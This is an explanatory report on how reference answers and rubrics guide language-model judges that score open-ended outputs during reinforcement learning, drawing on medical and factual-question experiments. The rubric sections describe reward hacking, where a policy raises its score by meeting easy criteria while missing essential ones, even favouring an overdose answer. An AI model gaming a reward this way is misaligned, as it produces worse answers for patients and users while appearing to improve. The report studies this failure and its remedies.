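# Rubrics and reference answers as partial anchors for judging open-ended outputs

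## Background: judging work that no program can check

Rubrics and reference answers are aids for grading the output of language models. A program can check some outputs without them, such as sums or code that comes with tests. No program can check medical advice, an essay or a research plan in this way, so developers often ask a second language model to grade the work against a reference answer or a rubric. A reference answer is one that someone has already accepted as good, and a rubric is a list of points that a good answer should meet. Developers use the grades to compare finished models and, especially since 2025, to train new ones.

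### A patient's question

Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024) collected 1,212 questions for *K-QA* from conversations between patients and doctors on the clinical platform K Health, and a team of the company's doctors wrote careful answers to 201 of them. One patient asked which blood-pressure treatment is best for someone who also has diabetes. The doctor recommended either ACE inhibitors or ARBs (two families of drugs that act on the same hormone system), alone or with certain other drugs, but never the two families together.

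Suppose a programmer wants to mark a model's answer to this question automatically. A search for the names of both drug families will pass an answer that tells the patient to take both, which the doctor ruled out. An exact comparison with the doctor's wording will fail nearly every good answer, since no two doctors write the same ninety words. ROUGE and BLEU are softer measures that count the words and phrases two texts share. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls these measures ineffective for open-ended questions. In the blood-pressure case, for example, a copy of the doctor's answer that drops the "not" from "but not both" still shares almost all its words with the original.

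For a maths problem with a known result, the reward can be 1 if the model's result is equivalent to the known one and 0 otherwise, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). For code, the reward can come from a test suite. Researchers call training on such signals reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Medicine mostly lacks these signals, partly because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the quality of an answer in such fields depends on factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning. An answer can be true in every sentence and still omit an important warning. In this report, a task is *open-ended* if no program can mark its output right or wrong.

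Doctors can grade such answers, but not at the scale that training requires. The 201 answers in K-QA took about 400 hours to write and cost roughly 26,000 dollars. Splitting them into separate statements and sorting the statements by importance cost another 3,500, bringing the total to nearly 150 dollars a question before any model's answers were graded. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on medical prompts from a set of about 20,000 and sampled 16 answers to each, so one pass through a set of that size would produce about 320,000 answers to grade. Researchers therefore use a language model as the grader, which Zheng and colleagues call "LLM-as-a-judge".

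### The training loop

The model being trained is the *policy*. The language model that scores its outputs is the *judge* (many papers call it a verifier), and the score is the *training reward*. Training pushes the policy toward whatever outputs the judge scores highly. If the judge gives high scores to both good answers and long ones, the policy's answers become better and longer, and nothing in the training procedure separates the two effects.

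Gunjal and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues both train with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round of it goes like this. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt (64 in DeepSeek's own experiments). The judge, or in the maths case a reward model or a program, scores each one. The procedure then compares each score with the rest of its group, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*. For answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$,

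$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Every token of the answer receives this same number. The policy's weights are then updated to make tokens more likely in answers with a positive advantage and less likely in answers with a negative one. To keep the update small, a clipping rule limits how much the policy can gain from changing a token's probability in one step, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts from an earlier copy of itself. Older methods trained a second network to predict how well the policy should do on a given prompt, but GRPO uses the group's mean instead.

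Four answers to the blood-pressure question might score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the best answer gets an advantage of about +1.4, the worst about −1.4, and the middle two get zero. If the judge had scored every answer 0.3 lower, all four advantages would be the same. So a judge can be too strict or too lenient without doing harm if it is equally so for every answer to a prompt, but it has to rank those answers correctly.

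Because of this division, scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 yield the same four advantages as before, although the differences may now be only noise in the judge. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related effect for right-or-wrong scores, where advantages are larger on questions that nearly all answers get right, or nearly all get wrong, because the spread is small. If a judge passes 15 answers out of 16, the one it fails lands almost four standard deviations below the mean. Training then pushes the policy strongly away from that answer, and just as strongly if the judge failed it by mistake. If all 16 get the same score, every difference from the mean is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

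### What an anchor settles and what it leaves open

An *anchor* is material that sets part of the judge's standard, either a reference answer or a rubric. A *reference answer* is an answer taken as good, and the judge compares the policy's output with it. A *rubric* is a list of weighted *criteria*, for one prompt or for many, and the judge usually marks each criterion met or not met. The word "rubric" comes from educational measurement. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, require the criteria in a rubric for language models to be written in plain language, organised in a definite way, and independent of one another. They also require that separate graders can check each criterion and get the same result.

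K-QA contains both a reference answer and a kind of rubric for the same question, although it does not use the word "rubric". The doctor's paragraph on blood pressure is the reference answer. The doctors drew three statements from it, which work as a small rubric with two levels of weight. The "Must Have" statement is that treatment includes either ACE inhibitors or ARBs but not both. The two "Nice to Have" statements list other drugs that may accompany each. The annotation guidelines warn against splitting the "Must Have" statement in two, because an answer recommending both drug families would then score well. A badly worded anchor can therefore reward a wrong answer even if the doctor behind it knew the right one.

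Another K-QA question, about taking the anxiety drug Buspar with the antidepressant Zoloft, shows more clearly how much an anchor helps. A model answered that the two have no known major interactions. The doctor had written that the combination may raise the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of serotonin. Without an anchor, a judge would need prior knowledge of this risk to catch the error. It might well lack that knowledge, since Manes and colleagues attribute the model's error partly to gaps in publicly available medical sources, and a judge trained on the same sources could have the same gaps. With the doctor's statement, the judge only has to detect that the two texts contradict each other.

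Deciding whether an answer meets a criterion still takes judgement. Manes and colleagues asked three physicians to decide, for 402 statements spread over 50 questions, whether a model's answer implied the statement, contradicted it or did neither. Any two physicians agreed 83.2% of the time. On the same task, GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' majority vote 83.0% of the time, which puts it about level with a physician. A judge that wrongly marks a criterion as met or not met makes an *application error*.

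The anchor does not cover some other matters at all. K-QA measures false claims by counting the doctor's statements that an answer contradicts, so an answer is not penalized for adding a false claim about a drug the doctor never mentioned. An *omission* is something that matters to quality but that no criterion mentions. With a reference answer and no rubric, the judge must also decide which parts of the reference are essential, whether a departure from it is a fault or a sound alternative, and how to treat anything extra. A rubric's author has already made many of these decisions for the answers they foresaw.

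Rubrics and reference answers are *partial* anchors because they supply only some of what the judge needs to know, and the judge supplies the rest. Gunjal and colleagues observe that the exact-match reward from mathematics is formally a rubric too, with a single criterion of weight one. That anchor is complete, so a program can replace the judge. The anchor for the patient's question is incomplete, so the judgment still depends on the judge's own ability.

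### Where these aids come from

Written standards for language models go back at least to Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), in which a model gave feedback on answers using the same list of principles for every prompt. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues proposed reference-guided grading for their test set MT-Bench, after GPT-4 as a judge had accepted wrong solutions to maths problems that it could solve when asked directly. Rule Based Rewards (2024) used written rules directly in the training reward, mainly for safety, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats it as a forerunner of later work. Prompt-specific criteria spread first in evaluation. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 medical conversations in HealthBench (2025). Within months of HealthBench's release, Gunjal and colleagues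 were using prompt-specific rubrics as rewards. Because physicians' rubrics were scarce, they had models write the criteria from reference answers.

### Three ways to outgrow the grading

Developers usually write rubrics and reference answers before training starts, and these stay fixed while the policy changes. *DeepSeekMath* describes a similar problem with learned reward models, noting that an old reward model may no longer be enough to supervise the current policy. Its researchers tried retraining the reward model on the policy's newer outputs. Mahmoud and colleagues raise the same worry about rubrics, citing work in which rubrics written in advance miss behaviour that emerges only during training. Saying that a policy has outgrown its grading can mean three things, which affect training differently.

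The policy may write a better answer than the reference. For example, the doctor's paragraph may predate a change in the guidelines, or the policy may mention an interaction that the doctor overlooked (Manes and colleagues acknowledge that physicians make dangerous errors too). A judge that sticks closely to the reference will mark the better answer down, and GRPO will then train the policy back towards the reference. How often this happens depends on how the judge treats answers that differ from the reference, so a reference answer doesn't necessarily limit how good the policy can become.

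When a policy meets every criterion in a rubric, its answers satisfy everything the rubric's author wrote down, but they are not necessarily better than anything the author could write. Once all the answers in a group earn full marks, their scores have no spread and the policy learns nothing more from the prompt, however much room for improvement remains. Shortly before that point, most of the remaining differences in score may come from errors in applying the rubric, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies those errors. Chen and colleagues call this exhaustion of criteria "rubric saturation".

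The policy may also write answers whose merits the judge cannot assess. For example, it might advise against giving this patient the usual drug, for reasons that depend on pharmacology the judge does not know and the anchor does not mention. The judge cannot tell whether the advice is right but must still return a score, so it will base the score on something else, perhaps how confident the answer sounds. With an exhausted rubric the training signal fades, but here the scores still differ. GRPO turns those differences into advantages, and the policy keeps changing, with no guarantee that it is improving.

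Better reference answers would address the problem with references, and longer or newer rubrics would address the problem of exhausted criteria. Neither obviously helps a judge that cannot follow the answer, unless the anchor happens to contain the knowledge the judge lacks. The central question is whether a policy that has become as capable as its judge can keep improving because anchors supply part of the standard, and for how long. At 150 dollars each, people will not write anchors for every prompt, and models already write many of them. If models write the criteria as well as apply them, a second question is whether the limit is the judge's skill at applying a criterion or the ability to think of the right one.

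## Reference answers: what they give a judge and where they mislead it

### From solving to comparing

MT-Bench, the test set that Zheng and colleagues built, includes a problem on finding the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), which is 3. A judge that sees only the question and a policy's answer has to calculate the area itself and compare the results. A mistake in the calculation can make the verdict wrong, and the judge may also skip the calculation and go by how sound the answer looks. If the judge also has a reference answer that ends in 3, it only needs to find the final figure in each text and check that the two agree.

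Zheng and colleagues measured the effect in 2023 on maths questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. With their standard prompt, GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict in 14 of 20 cases. When prompted to solve the problem step by step before judging, it failed in 6. When it also had a reference answer, it failed in 3.

GPT-4 had written that reference itself before it saw the answers it was to judge, so the reference contained nothing that GPT-4 could not already produce. It helped because GPT-4 often repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading, even when it worked through the problem. A solution written beforehand can't pick up that mistake. Twenty cases is a tiny sample and GPT-4 is long superseded, but the test is still useful for separating two benefits of a reference. A reference can supply knowledge that the judge lacks, and it can keep the judge from being misled by the answer it is grading,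 but one that the judge writes itself offers only the second benefit.

A reference answer can also be wrong. MT-Bench used GPT-4's answers as the default references for its maths and reasoning questions, and *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that 15 of the 40 were incorrect or inconsistent. One of them is the reference for the triangle question, which drops a minus sign, gets an area of 0 and concludes that the three points lie on one line. A judge that compares answers faithfully with this reference will fail every policy that gives the correct answer, 3.

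### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested how well a model grades answers to questions that it gets wrong itself. They corrected the MT-Bench references by hand and added 160 new questions on business and finance, with references by human experts. Each new question took about an hour to create. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three analysts marked every answer right or wrong. The researchers dropped the 13% of cases in which the analysts reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges, so the researchers knew which questions each judge had answered correctly.

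They report each judge's agreement with the analysts as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two graders would reach by luck. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1 - p_o}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that agrees with the analysts in 90% of cases, when chance alone would produce 50% agreement, has a kappa of 0.8.

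In one of the two tasks the judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and had to pick the correct one. These are the results for GPT-4o and for Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model:

| Judge | Reference | All questions | Judge had answered correctly | Judge had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | its own answer | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
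| GPT-4o | human-written | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | none | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | its own answer | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | human-written | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

With its own answers as references, GPT-4o is a good judge of the questions it can answer and close to useless on the rest, a difference hidden by its passable overall score of 0.64. Its own references may even have lowered its score on the questions it can't answer, from 0.28 to 0.14, although the margins of error overlap. The human reference nearly closes the gap between the two kinds of question. This matters for training because, as a policy improves, more of what it still has to learn involves questions that the judge can't answer either.

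The researchers also say that a weak judge with a good reference can beat a strong judge with a poor one. This held when the judges marked single answers right or wrong, where Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.63 with human references and GPT-4o scored 0.52 with its own. But when they chose between two answers, GPT-4o scored higher, at 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56. GPT-4o also stayed far ahead of Qwen on this task when both used the same human references. So a good reference makes up for part of a judge's weakness, but comparing two texts also takes ability.

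Krumdick and colleagues tested how much ability a judge needs to use a reference by replacing the judge with simple measures that picked whichever answer most resembled the human reference. ROUGE, which measures word overlap, reached a kappa of 0.26, and the best of several measures that compare numerical summaries of the texts' meaning reached 0.38. With the same references, the weakest language-model judge reached 0.50 and the strongest 0.87. One wrong figure in a worked solution, like the dropped "not" in the blood-pressure answer, hardly changes the score such a measure gives.

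To test the effect of a bad reference, the researchers edited the human references so that each kept its style but reached a false answer. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' agreement with the analysts was 0.69 with the human references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the falsified ones. A reference taken from an unrelated question did not lower agreement (0.50). The judges mostly followed the false references and marked correct answers wrong, though sometimes a judge detected the error and overruled the reference. When the references were GPT-4o's own answers, which people had first checked were correct, agreement was 0.61, about as high as with human-written references. People can therefore check references instead of writing them, which saves work at least where checking an answer is easier than solving the question.

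The design slightly overstates the judges' accuracy because the analysts graded with the same human references in view. A mistake in a reference would have misled both analyst and judge, and their shared error would have counted as agreement. Such mistakes are probably rare here, since every new question had one definite answer and someone had verified each reference at least twice, but they would be harder to rule out in medicine.

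### References for open-ended answers

Open-ended tasks have many acceptable answers, unlike a business calculation, which has one right result. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested references on such tasks, including conversation and summaries written to instructions. They used five datasets in which people had picked the better of two answers. GPT-4o wrote the references, and 11 weaker models acted as judges. A judge's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the answer people picked, so guessing would score 50%.

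Shi and colleagues wrote two prompts that explain how the judge should use the reference. In RefEval, the judge decides which answer follows the instruction better. The prompt describes the reference as effective and factually correct, and instructs the judge to check facts against it, consider how closely each answer matches it, and discourage material that goes beyond it. In RefMatch, the judge assesses only similarity to the reference.

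These instructions mattered more than the reference alone. An older prompt, which showed the judge GPT-4o's reference with little guidance, averaged 74.0%. The same prompt averaged 73.3% with a reference the judge had written itself, so the stronger model's reference added less than a point. RefMatch averaged 77.7% and RefEval 79.1%. Shi and colleagues report a gain of 6.8 points, but part of that comes from better wording. Their own prompt scored 73.7% without any reference, and RefEval gains 5.4 points over it.

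Weak judges gained the most. Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9% and one mid-sized judge got slightly worse. We would expect this if the reference supplies knowledge, since GPT-4o's answer would add little for a judge that is nearly as good as GPT-4o. In a smaller test on one deliberately tricky dataset, human-edited references also improved frontier judges.

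The researchers then used such judges for training by having a policy judge its own outputs. DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, wrote a reference for each of 60,000 instructions, for about 40 dollars in total. In the first stage, the policy learned to imitate these references. In the second, it wrote five answers to each instruction and judged every pair with the reference in view, making ten comparisons per instruction and 600,000 in all. The best and worst answers to each instruction became a training pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one while limiting how far the policy drifts from its starting point.

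Two benchmarks measured the results, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which a strong language model compares the policy's answers with GPT-4's. The scores for Llama 3 8B were:

| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.0 | 27.1 |
| Imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| Then judging itself without references | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| Then judging itself with references | 73.1 | 58.7 |
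| Then using a trained reward model instead | 73.9 | 58.6 |

The first four rows came in the same order for a second policy, built on Qwen2.5 7B, and for that policy judging with references beat the reward model. So references made self-judging about as good as a reward model that someone else had trained on preference data. But most of the second-stage gain came without references. On AlpacaEval, judging without them added 13.6 points over imitation, and adding them gained another 5.6.

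Shi and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the author of the references. Judging with references still beat judging without them, by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. The reason for this gap between the benchmarks is unclear. The benefit also varied by task, and was large for coding and maths in both policies but smaller for creative tasks in the Qwen policy.

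The references in these runs came from a much stronger model, which scores 84.8 and 94.9 on the two benchmarks, so the runs don't show a model improving through its own judgement alone. The policies finished well below those scores, so the experiment also doesn't show what happens when a policy catches up with the model that wrote its references. Language models also judged both benchmarks, so some of the gain may reflect a style that such judges rate highly.

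### When the judge has learned a different answer

A reference can correct a judge only if the judge follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges do this. They took factual questions from four datasets, replaced the true references with false ones, and told judges to grade by the reference they were shown. For a question whose answer is the footballer Gianluigi Buffon, they swapped in either a plausible wrong name (Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper) or a random one (Joyce John II, who never played football). They kept only swaps that all thirteen judges recognised as wrong. For each question they also wrote two full-sentence answers, one that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the swapped one.

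Each question therefore gives four cases. With the original reference, the judge should accept the answer naming Buffon and reject the one naming Lehmann. With the swapped reference, it should do the reverse. A judge that ignored the reference and went by the facts would get both original cases right and both swapped cases wrong. A judge that rejected everything would get half the cases right under either reference.

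Random swaps of the reference answer cut GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. Accuracy fell most on answers that plainly matched the swapped reference, because the judges kept rejecting them. Plausible swaps reduced accuracy less, to 77.1% for GPT-4o. Step-by-step reasoning prompts, worked examples and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

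Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't remove the weakness. Their results support this for size within some model families, where the larger model was sometimes worse, but models that reason at length before answering did better. Qwen 3 30B dropped to 49.3% on the random science swaps, while its reasoning version stayed at 85.2%. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on the same test and at most 2.8 on any of the four datasets. For a developer who can afford such a judge, refusal to follow the reference looks like a modest problem, at least on short factual questions.

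It also seems odd to blame a judge for refusing to accept a falsehood. In practice the reference is usually right, and the worrying case is a judge that has learned something wrong. One part of the experiment comes close to this case. For each judge, Lee and colleagues picked out questions that it had answered differently from the original reference, and used the judge's own answer as the swapped reference. The judges' accuracy was nearly the same under both references. The researchers take this as evidence that judges grade reliably when the reference fits what they have learned. But the original reference contradicted the judge on these questions, and the judges did about as well with it, which suggests that they will often accept a correction.

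The results in *No Free Labels* are consistent with this, since human references helped GPT-4o most on the questions it had got wrong. This is probably because a model that answers a question wrongly often has no firm answer to it, so little outweighs the reference. That would also explain why Krumdick and colleagues saw judges follow false reference answers for long calculations, while Lee and colleagues saw them reject false ones for well-known facts. Lee and colleagues also found that swapping a famous person into the reference caused more trouble than swapping in an obscure one.

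If this is right, the references most at risk are those that correct something that appeared many times in the judge's training data. For example, if a treatment guideline changed after the judge's training ended, the new reference has to outweigh thousands of pages that repeat the old advice.

### When the judge writes the reference

References take the least work to obtain when the judge writes them itself, as GPT-4 did in 2023. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested such references with 11 judges on 21 tasks in *Do Before You Judge*. The judge first answers the question, then uses its own answer as the reference when marking another model's answer correct or incorrect.

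Lin and colleagues first looked at judging without a reference. Models that answer well overall also tend to judge well, but on individual questions, whether a judge could answer correctly was usually only weakly related to whether it judged correctly. They measured this with a partial correlation, which controls for whether the answer being judged was correct. The control is needed because judges tend to approve answers, and a judge that does so will do well whenever the answer happens to be right. Mistral Large 2, for instance, called answers correct about 22 percentage points more often than they were. The partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset.

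So judges often misgrade answers to questions they can answer correctly themselves. On MMLU Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 405B scored only around 60% when judging other models' wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly. Showing the judge its own answer makes the disagreement with the other model's answer visible. With these self-written references, the partial correlation rose by 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations.

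Linking judging more closely to answering helps only if the judge's answers are good. On MMLU Pro, the method beat ordinary step-by-step judging once the judge's own accuracy passed 50%. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ on other datasets, and they warn that a judge whose own answer is wrong will penalise correct answers for not matching it. GPT-4o's drop from 0.78 to 0.14 in the table above is another example of this effect.

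In training, the errors would also be systematic. Suppose the policy and judge are equally capable and share a false belief about a drug, as two copies of one model would. The policy's answer then matches the judge's self-written reference and earns full marks. An answer that happens to be correct loses marks, and training makes it rarer. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly passed their own incorrect answers more often than other models' incorrect answers, and the difference was particularly large when the judge had no reference or one it had written itself. Self-written references can therefore help a policy use its knowledge more consistently, but they add no outside knowledge.

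### When the policy's answer is better than the reference

None of these experiments directly tests a reference that is true but no longer the best answer available. The patient's question about blood pressure and diabetes shows how such a reference could mislead a judge. Suppose three of the policy's answers repeat only the three statements in the doctor's reference. A fourth repeats them too, but adds that neither ACE inhibitors nor ARBs are safe in pregnancy and that the patient will need blood tests for potassium and kidney function. Both additions are true, and the first could prevent serious harm to a child.

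Now let the judge score closeness to the reference. A simple way is to take the share of the answer's statements that appear in the reference (precision) and the share of the reference's statements that appear in the answer (recall), and to combine them as

$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The three plain answers have a precision and a recall of 1, so each scores 1. The fourth, which includes the pregnancy warning, also has a recall of 1, but only three of its five statements appear in the reference, so its precision is 0.6 and its score is 0.75. The group's mean score is about 0.94 and its standard deviation about 0.11, so GRPO gives each plain answer an advantage of about +0.6 and the fourth about −1.7. Training therefore makes the plain answers more likely and the fourth, which is the best of the group, less likely.

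A real judge doesn't compute this formula, and a good one might see the value of the warning. But RefEval, the more accurate of the two prompts in Shi and colleagues' tests, tells the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. This rule makes sense when the reference comes from a much stronger model, because what a weak policy adds is more likely to be padding or error than insight. As the policy approaches that model in ability, its additions become more likely to be improvements, and the rule starts to discourage them.

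An answer can also differ from the reference and be just as good. One MT-Bench prompt asks for a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii. If the reference describes a volcano and a night market, a post about canoeing and old temples may be just as engaging, but a judge that follows RefMatch will prefer a weaker post about volcanoes. Over many prompts, training on that judge's scores would narrow what the policy writes without making it better.

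A looser instruction could let the judge treat the reference as one acceptable answer and give credit for sound additions and alternatives. The judge would then have to decide, without help from the reference, whether an unfamiliar addition is sound. If it doesn't know that these drugs are dangerous in pregnancy, it can't tell the warning from an invented one. A strict comparison is safer than a loose one against the judge's own false beliefs, but harsher on answers that improve on the reference. Which is better depends on whether the policy or the author of the references is more often right where they differ, and that can change during a training run.

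Another approach is to replace the reference answer with evidence. *FinTradeBench* (2026), a test of financial reasoning, gives its judge the evidence available at the time of the question as a factual anchor. The judge can then credit an answer that reaches a different but well-supported conclusion. However, it has to follow the reasoning from evidence to conclusion, which is part of the work a reference answer saves.

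A judge given only a reference answer has to infer which points matter most, whereas a list of weighted criteria specifies this. Gunjal and colleagues have compared rewards based on such lists with rewards based on the reference answer alone.

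## Rubrics: how a list of criteria becomes a reward

### Writing criteria for one prompt

Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write a *prompt-specific* rubric of 7 to 20 criteria from each question and its reference answer. One of their medical questions is about a man of 65 kg whose blood has become dangerously acidic, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, a standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) in total. But correcting the acidity too quickly is risky, so the answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq. The model turned this into seven criteria, paraphrased here with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training:

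| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the total amount | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 mEq before adjusting the dose | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | Important | 0.7 |
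| Notes that the blood values show severe acidosis needing caution | Optional | 0.3 |
| Does not give the full amount without mentioning the risk | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The instructions to the rubric-writing model define essential criteria as those a response must meet to be valid. Important criteria strongly affect quality, optional ones are nice to have, and pitfalls are common mistakes. The model also proposed a number for each criterion, but the researchers set one weight per category by hand for training. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for the medical questions, and o3-mini wrote them for about 20,000 science questions. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum.

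A rubric written this way can go well beyond the reference. For one chemistry question, the reference answer is a single sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. Its rubric has seven criteria, including one that requires an explanation in terms of polarity and another that requires an explanation of how "immulcifiers" (the question's word, presumably a garbled "emulsifiers") affect solubility. Under the formula below, the reference answer would score only 0.36 on its own rubric. The model drew the criteria that go beyond the reference from the question and its own knowledge, so the rubric's quality depends on the model that writes it as well as on the reference.

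### Adding up the verdicts

In *explicit aggregation*, the judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the weights of those it meets. If $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. Under GRPO this division has no effect on training, because all the answers in a group share one rubric and the advantage formula cancels any constant factor.

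Suppose the blood-pressure question from earlier has a rubric with one criterion of each kind. The essential one is to recommend an ACE inhibitor or an ARB. The important one is to advise blood tests for potassium and kidney function, and the optional one is to name other drugs that may be added. The pitfall is to recommend both drug families together. The weights add up to 2.9, so the possible scores include these:

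| Answer | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meets everything | 2.9 | 1.00 |
| Misses only the optional criterion | 2.6 | 0.90 |
| Misses only the important criterion | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Falls only into the pitfall | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| Misses only the essential criterion | 1.9 | 0.66 |

The scores rank the answers sensibly, but the margins are small. An answer that tells the patient to take both drug families still earns more than two thirds of the marks. K-QA's guidelines warn of this danger when a rubric splits "either but not both" into two criteria.

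### Trading away the vital criterion

Summing the points lets an answer make up for failing any criterion by meeting others. An answer that never recommends a suitable drug but meets the other three criteria scores 0.66. An answer that recommends the right drug and avoids the dangerous combination but omits the other two points gets the same score, even though a patient could use only this second answer.

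Longer rubrics dilute the essential criteria further. With the average length and mix of categories in the medical set, one essential criterion carries about 18% of the total weight, although an answer that misses it is invalid under the instructions. On the bicarbonate rubric, an answer that just recommends 150 mEq over four hours would earn 1.0 for the dose and 0.9 for avoiding the pitfall, which is 1.9 out of 5.3, or 0.36. Another answer might apply the formula, use the patient's data correctly, note that the acidosis is severe and needs caution, and then recommend all 780 mEq, five times the reference dose. It would earn 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, which is 2.0 out of 5.3, or 0.38. If both answers were in the same group, GRPO would favour the one that recommends the overdose.

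*Reward hacking* means raising the training reward without improving the quality it is meant to measure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) applies the term to a policy that learns to make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. Training encourages this when the critical criterion is harder to meet. Suppose one change to the policy would raise its chance of meeting an essential criterion, worth 1.0 points, from 5% to 10%, and another would raise its chance of meeting an optional criterion, worth 0.3 points, from 20% to 90%. The expected gains are 1.0 × 0.05 = 0.05 points and 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21 points, so improving on the optional criterion earns about four times as much reward.

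A small experiment fits this pattern. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on prompts with about seven expert-written criteria each, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. On 81 validation prompts, the mean rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best checkpoint. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while the model still missed some about content and facts. However, the researchers sorted the criteria into these groups by keyword and call the analysis exploratory.

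One remedy is to make the sum conditional on the essential criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge gives graded scores, and the reward drops to zero if any essential criterion scores below half or if the answer only partly meets two or more essential criteria. *CARE* (2026) sets hard constraints against reward hacking and multiplies the whole sum by zero if the answer breaks any of them. With a gate on the essential criterion, the blood-pressure answer that recommends no suitable drug falls from 0.66 to 0, while the one that omits the blood tests stays at 0.76.

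Gates also have drawbacks. If the policy can't yet meet the essential criterion, all its answers to that prompt score zero and it learns nothing from them, whereas a plain sum would reward progress on the other criteria. An answer also scores zero if the grader wrongly marks a gated criterion as unmet.

Some criteria also make sense only if the answer meets another criterion. For example, explaining why the first bicarbonate dose is small is worth little if the recommended dose is wrong. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) argues that a flat sum of scores ignores such dependencies. Its method arranges the criteria in a graph and adjusts the judge's score for each criterion based on the ones it depends on.

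The weights don't fully determine how much each criterion counts, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out. A judge that gives graded scores may put good and bad answers further apart on one criterion than on another. If it gives good answers 0.9 and bad ones 0.1 on accuracy, but 0.6 and 0.4 on tone, accuracy has four times the influence of tone even when their weights are equal.

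There is also evidence that how verdicts are combined matters little. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and varied only the weights and the aggregation method. No variant was consistently better, and with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, a different weighting improved accuracy by just 0.27 percentage points. But the experiment measured how well rubrics grade existing answers. During training, a policy moves toward whatever answers the combined score overrates, so a flaw that rarely affects existing answers could matter more.

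### Criteria that describe faults

Gunjal and colleagues phrase a pitfall as something to avoid, so an answer earns 0.9 for not making the mistake. The alternative is to phrase it as a fault and give it a negative weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the usual formula for this, and Rao and Callison-Burch use it too:

$$r = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}\right).$$

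The denominator counts only the positive weights, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and has no faults scores 1. The clip raises negative results to 0.

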